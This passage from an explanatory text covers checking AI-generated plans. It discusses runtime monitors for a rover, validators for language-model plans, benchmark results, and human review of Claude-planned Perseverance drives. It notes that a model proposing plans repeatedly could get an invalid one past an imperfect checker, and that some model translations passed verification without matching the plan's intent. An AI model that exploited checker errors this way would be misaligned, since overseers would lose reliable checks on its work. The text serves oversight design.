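| Drive home | 2 (trusted controller) | 2 |

With 10 units, the monitor blocks the warm-up and the rover goes home without a picture, even though the plan was valid. With 14 units, it can take the picture and still return. The guarantee therefore requires 4 extra units, the amount the drive home uses. If the rover can also wait safely at the rock, the trusted controller never needs to drive and 10 units are enough.

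The proof is similar to the one behind a certificate of unsolvability. Engineers define a set of recoverable states that contains the starting state and no dangerous ones, then show that the trusted controller can always stay inside it. The monitor blocks any command that would lead outside the set. But the proof relies on the monitor's predictions being accurate. If soft ground makes each drive use 5 units, a rover that starts with 11 will reach the rock with 6 and get home with only 1. To allow for this, engineers would have to base the limits on the worst drive they expect rather than the usual one.

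### Plans from language models

Checking each plan is most attractive when nobody can verify the planner, as with a language model. It has no separate reasoning engine to prove correct and no domain model to inspect. Its knowledge of actions and their effects is spread over billions of parameters, and the same request may produce different plans. A validator can still check any plan the language model returns if someone has written a domain model for the validator to use.

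*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* used a validator in this way on 360 newly created planning problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of them, and the best conventional planner for 234. The much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Validation makes Gemini's 245 plans as trustworthy as a conventional planner's, but it doesn't help with the other 115 problems, for which Gemini found no valid plan.

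Gemini did worse when the experimenters replaced the meaningful names in the problems with meaningless ones, which suggests that it relies partly on what words like "drive" usually mean. This could be a risk on a spacecraft with unusual equipment, where an action may not do what its name suggests. A validator uses only the stated preconditions and effects, so it would reject a plan that broke those rules by relying on a name's usual meaning.

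A language model can also write the formal description of a problem and leave the rest to other programs. The agents in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) work this way, using the planning language PDDL. With GPT-5.4, they solved every problem in three of four sets from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests, and over 90% in the fourth, much better than GPT-5.4 did on its own. With Gemini 3 Flash, using PDDL made almost no difference, because the model already averaged about 97% without it. A formal description also lets a validator check the plan, but if the language model misread the task, the validator will check the plan against that misreading.

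Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tried to do without a prepared domain model. They gave a language model a task and a plan in ordinary English, both from PlanBench. The language model translated them into a verification model and a temporal-logic property, and the model checker NuSMV decided whether the plan reached its goal. They compared this with simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid:

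| Method | Language model | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then run NuSMV | GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| Translate, then run NuSMV | GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| Ask directly | GPT-4o | 80.4% | 0% |
| Ask directly | GPT-5 | 99.6% | 0% |

The percentages of correct verdicts leave out plans that received no verdict. If those count as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV gave correct verdicts on about 89% of the plans. So for both language models, adding the model checker made the verdicts less accurate. NuSMV was probably not at fault, since it checks only the translation it receives. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

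The formal route still lets an engineer read, correct and reuse the translation, an advantage these percentages don't measure. A direct answer of "valid" provides nothing to inspect. But for problems like PlanBench's, which also exist in PDDL, an ordinary validator would be better than either method, so the translation is worth trying mainly when the task exists only in English.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. GPT-5 with NuSMV rejected about 1 valid plan in 15, which wastes effort but does no damage. From the published figures, it accepted about 0.7% of the invalid plans. This sounds low, but a language model can keep proposing plans until one passes. If it proposes 100 different invalid plans for a problem it can't solve, and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is

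1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Repeated attempts are therefore safe with an exact validator but not with one that occasionally makes mistakes. A mission that uses an imperfect validator should limit the number of attempts.

### Two drives on Mars

The Perseverance rover's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 are a practical example of checking a language model's plan. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples in images from orbit, then plotted a route using waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the language the mission's human planners use.

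According to JPL, running the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover was meant to ensure that they were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes the same simulation, which the mission uses daily, as a check on where the rover would be at each point and what hazards it would meet.

The engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, but these were not separate tests, and many of them probably have little to do with whether the route is good. Neither account gives the limits the variables had to stay within or reports whether any earlier version of the route failed the simulation.

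JPL's engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes. They adjusted the route in a narrow corridor between sand ripples because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. A simulation based only on the orbital data would have lacked this information too, and might have accepted the original route. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit in 2009.

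The rover did some checking itself during the drives, using navigation software that steers around obstacles between waypoints based on camera images. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how the mission's planners can later study why the rover selected one path over the others it evaluated.

Rejecting Claude's route would have had only minor consequences, because the rover could have stayed where it was while people planned the drive by hand, as they had done for 28 years. JPL hopes eventually to put such AI tools on board rovers, helicopters and drones. With the planner on board, nobody would compare the route with photographs before the drive began, and the vehicle would need a fallback it could carry out alone. A rover on firm ground can usually stop and wait for instructions, but a helicopter in the air first has to find somewhere to land.
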